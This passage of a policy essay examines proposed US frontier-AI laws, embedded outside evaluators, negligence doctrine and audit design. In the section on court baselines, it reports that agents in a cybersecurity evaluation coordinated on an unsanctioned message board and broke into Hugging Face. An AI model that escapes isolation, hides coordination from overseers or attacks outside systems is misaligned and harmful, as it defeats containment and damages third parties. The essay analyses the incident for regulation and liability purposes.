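Anthropic has drafted a lighter version, a confidential bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, so new ones could start work sooner, but the government would lose its simplest way of removing bad ones. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary acts first and the developer challenges the order afterwards. Going to court first gives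 developers more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated official, but leaves the public less protected if the danger is real and the court takes a month. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic agreed to rewrite that wording.

Some AI developers have given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential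 information and ask for delays.

Embedding evaluators eases the limits on access and time that constrained most of the tests in earlier cases. An evaluator who works in the building for months can investigate a strange log entry that a two-week visitor would never see. Comparing embedded evaluators to bank examiners overstates their power, though. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank that ignores them can face orders and fines. Embedded evaluators can only write reports, and a company could presumably end the arrangement when it expired. The results also aren't comparable yet, because OpenAI and Anthropic give different people different access under different terms. METR works at both, so it could at least ask each company the same questions, which would provide a small voluntary baseline.

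### What a court can ask without a baseline

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

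No court has ruled on the allegation. If the case depends on negligence, the court will have to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and no statute lists the precautions for testing 1,200 agents at once.

Courts can hold companies responsible without such a list. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, and no law required them. The court held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. OpenAI therefore could not count on winning by showing that its rivals were equally lax.

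Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, the same judge, Learned Hand, proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose better isolation would have cost $5 million and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in from 10% to 1%. The expected saving is:

(10% − 1%) × $100 million = $9 million

A careful company would have paid the $5 million. But each side would bring experts to dispute every number. If the chance had fallen only from 4% to 1%, the saving would be $3 million, and a careful company would not have paid. A rule that test agents must have no working route to outside systems would replace most of that argument with the factual question of whether such a route existed.

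SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own published framework, so a specific promise in it about isolating models would help the state's case. NIST's catalogue requires federal systems to monitor and control traffic at their boundaries. A court could treat that requirement as evidence of what ordinary care involves, although the catalogue does not bind private firms and NIST did not write the control to address attacks by models a company is testing.

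A detailed baseline would not settle every such case. In many American courts, breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, but following one is usually not a complete defence. If OpenAI had obeyed a rule that turned out to be too weak, California could still argue that a careful developer would have done more. This partly answers the worry that baselines shield companies from liability, but it also means that complying gives companies less certainty than they might hope for.

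The FRONTIER Act would have helped only a little here. The bill counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report a loss of control. But the bill's safeguards concern incidents with more than 50 serious casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A framework written for those incidents might not have addressed a smaller break-in.

### Ageing rules, large firms and box-ticking

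Critics of baselines often argue that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation answers that the FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers can change their methods, and the under secretary must revoke a licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. The minimum requirements for frameworks also get a yearly review. Some controls, such as the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data, should go out of date slowly in any case.

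The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated because the under secretary may raise it but not lower it. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a new developer could train an equally dangerous one without falling under the Act. Letting the under secretary also lower the threshold would fix this.

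The objection about large firms is weaker than usual because of the spending thresholds. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argued in a statement that they spare smaller companies needless federal red tape. If the yearly audit cost $2 million, the total over three years would be $6 million, or 0.6% of the minimum AI spending that qualifies a developer as large. Compliance was a far heavier burden for the small machine shops that supply the Pentagon. Large firms might still influence the content of the rules, since frameworks must draw on "widely-accepted" industry practice, and the biggest developers largely decide what that is. The under secretary would have to publish proposed rules for comment, so rivals and critics could object, though with fewer lawyers than the large firms have.

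Box-ticking is the hardest of these objections to answer. A developer could write a weak framework, follow it exactly and pass its audit every year. The verifier is meant to catch this and may well do so, but the developer can decline its advice without being fined.

The under secretary could close much of that gap with powers already in the bill. The minimum requirements could require every large developer's framework to include a yearly attempt to steal the weights, by testers who start with an ordinary employee's account, and a deadline for fixing any flaws they find. Because developers must comply with their frameworks, one that missed the deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day. It would not be fined for the break-in itself, so it would have less reason to hire weak testers.
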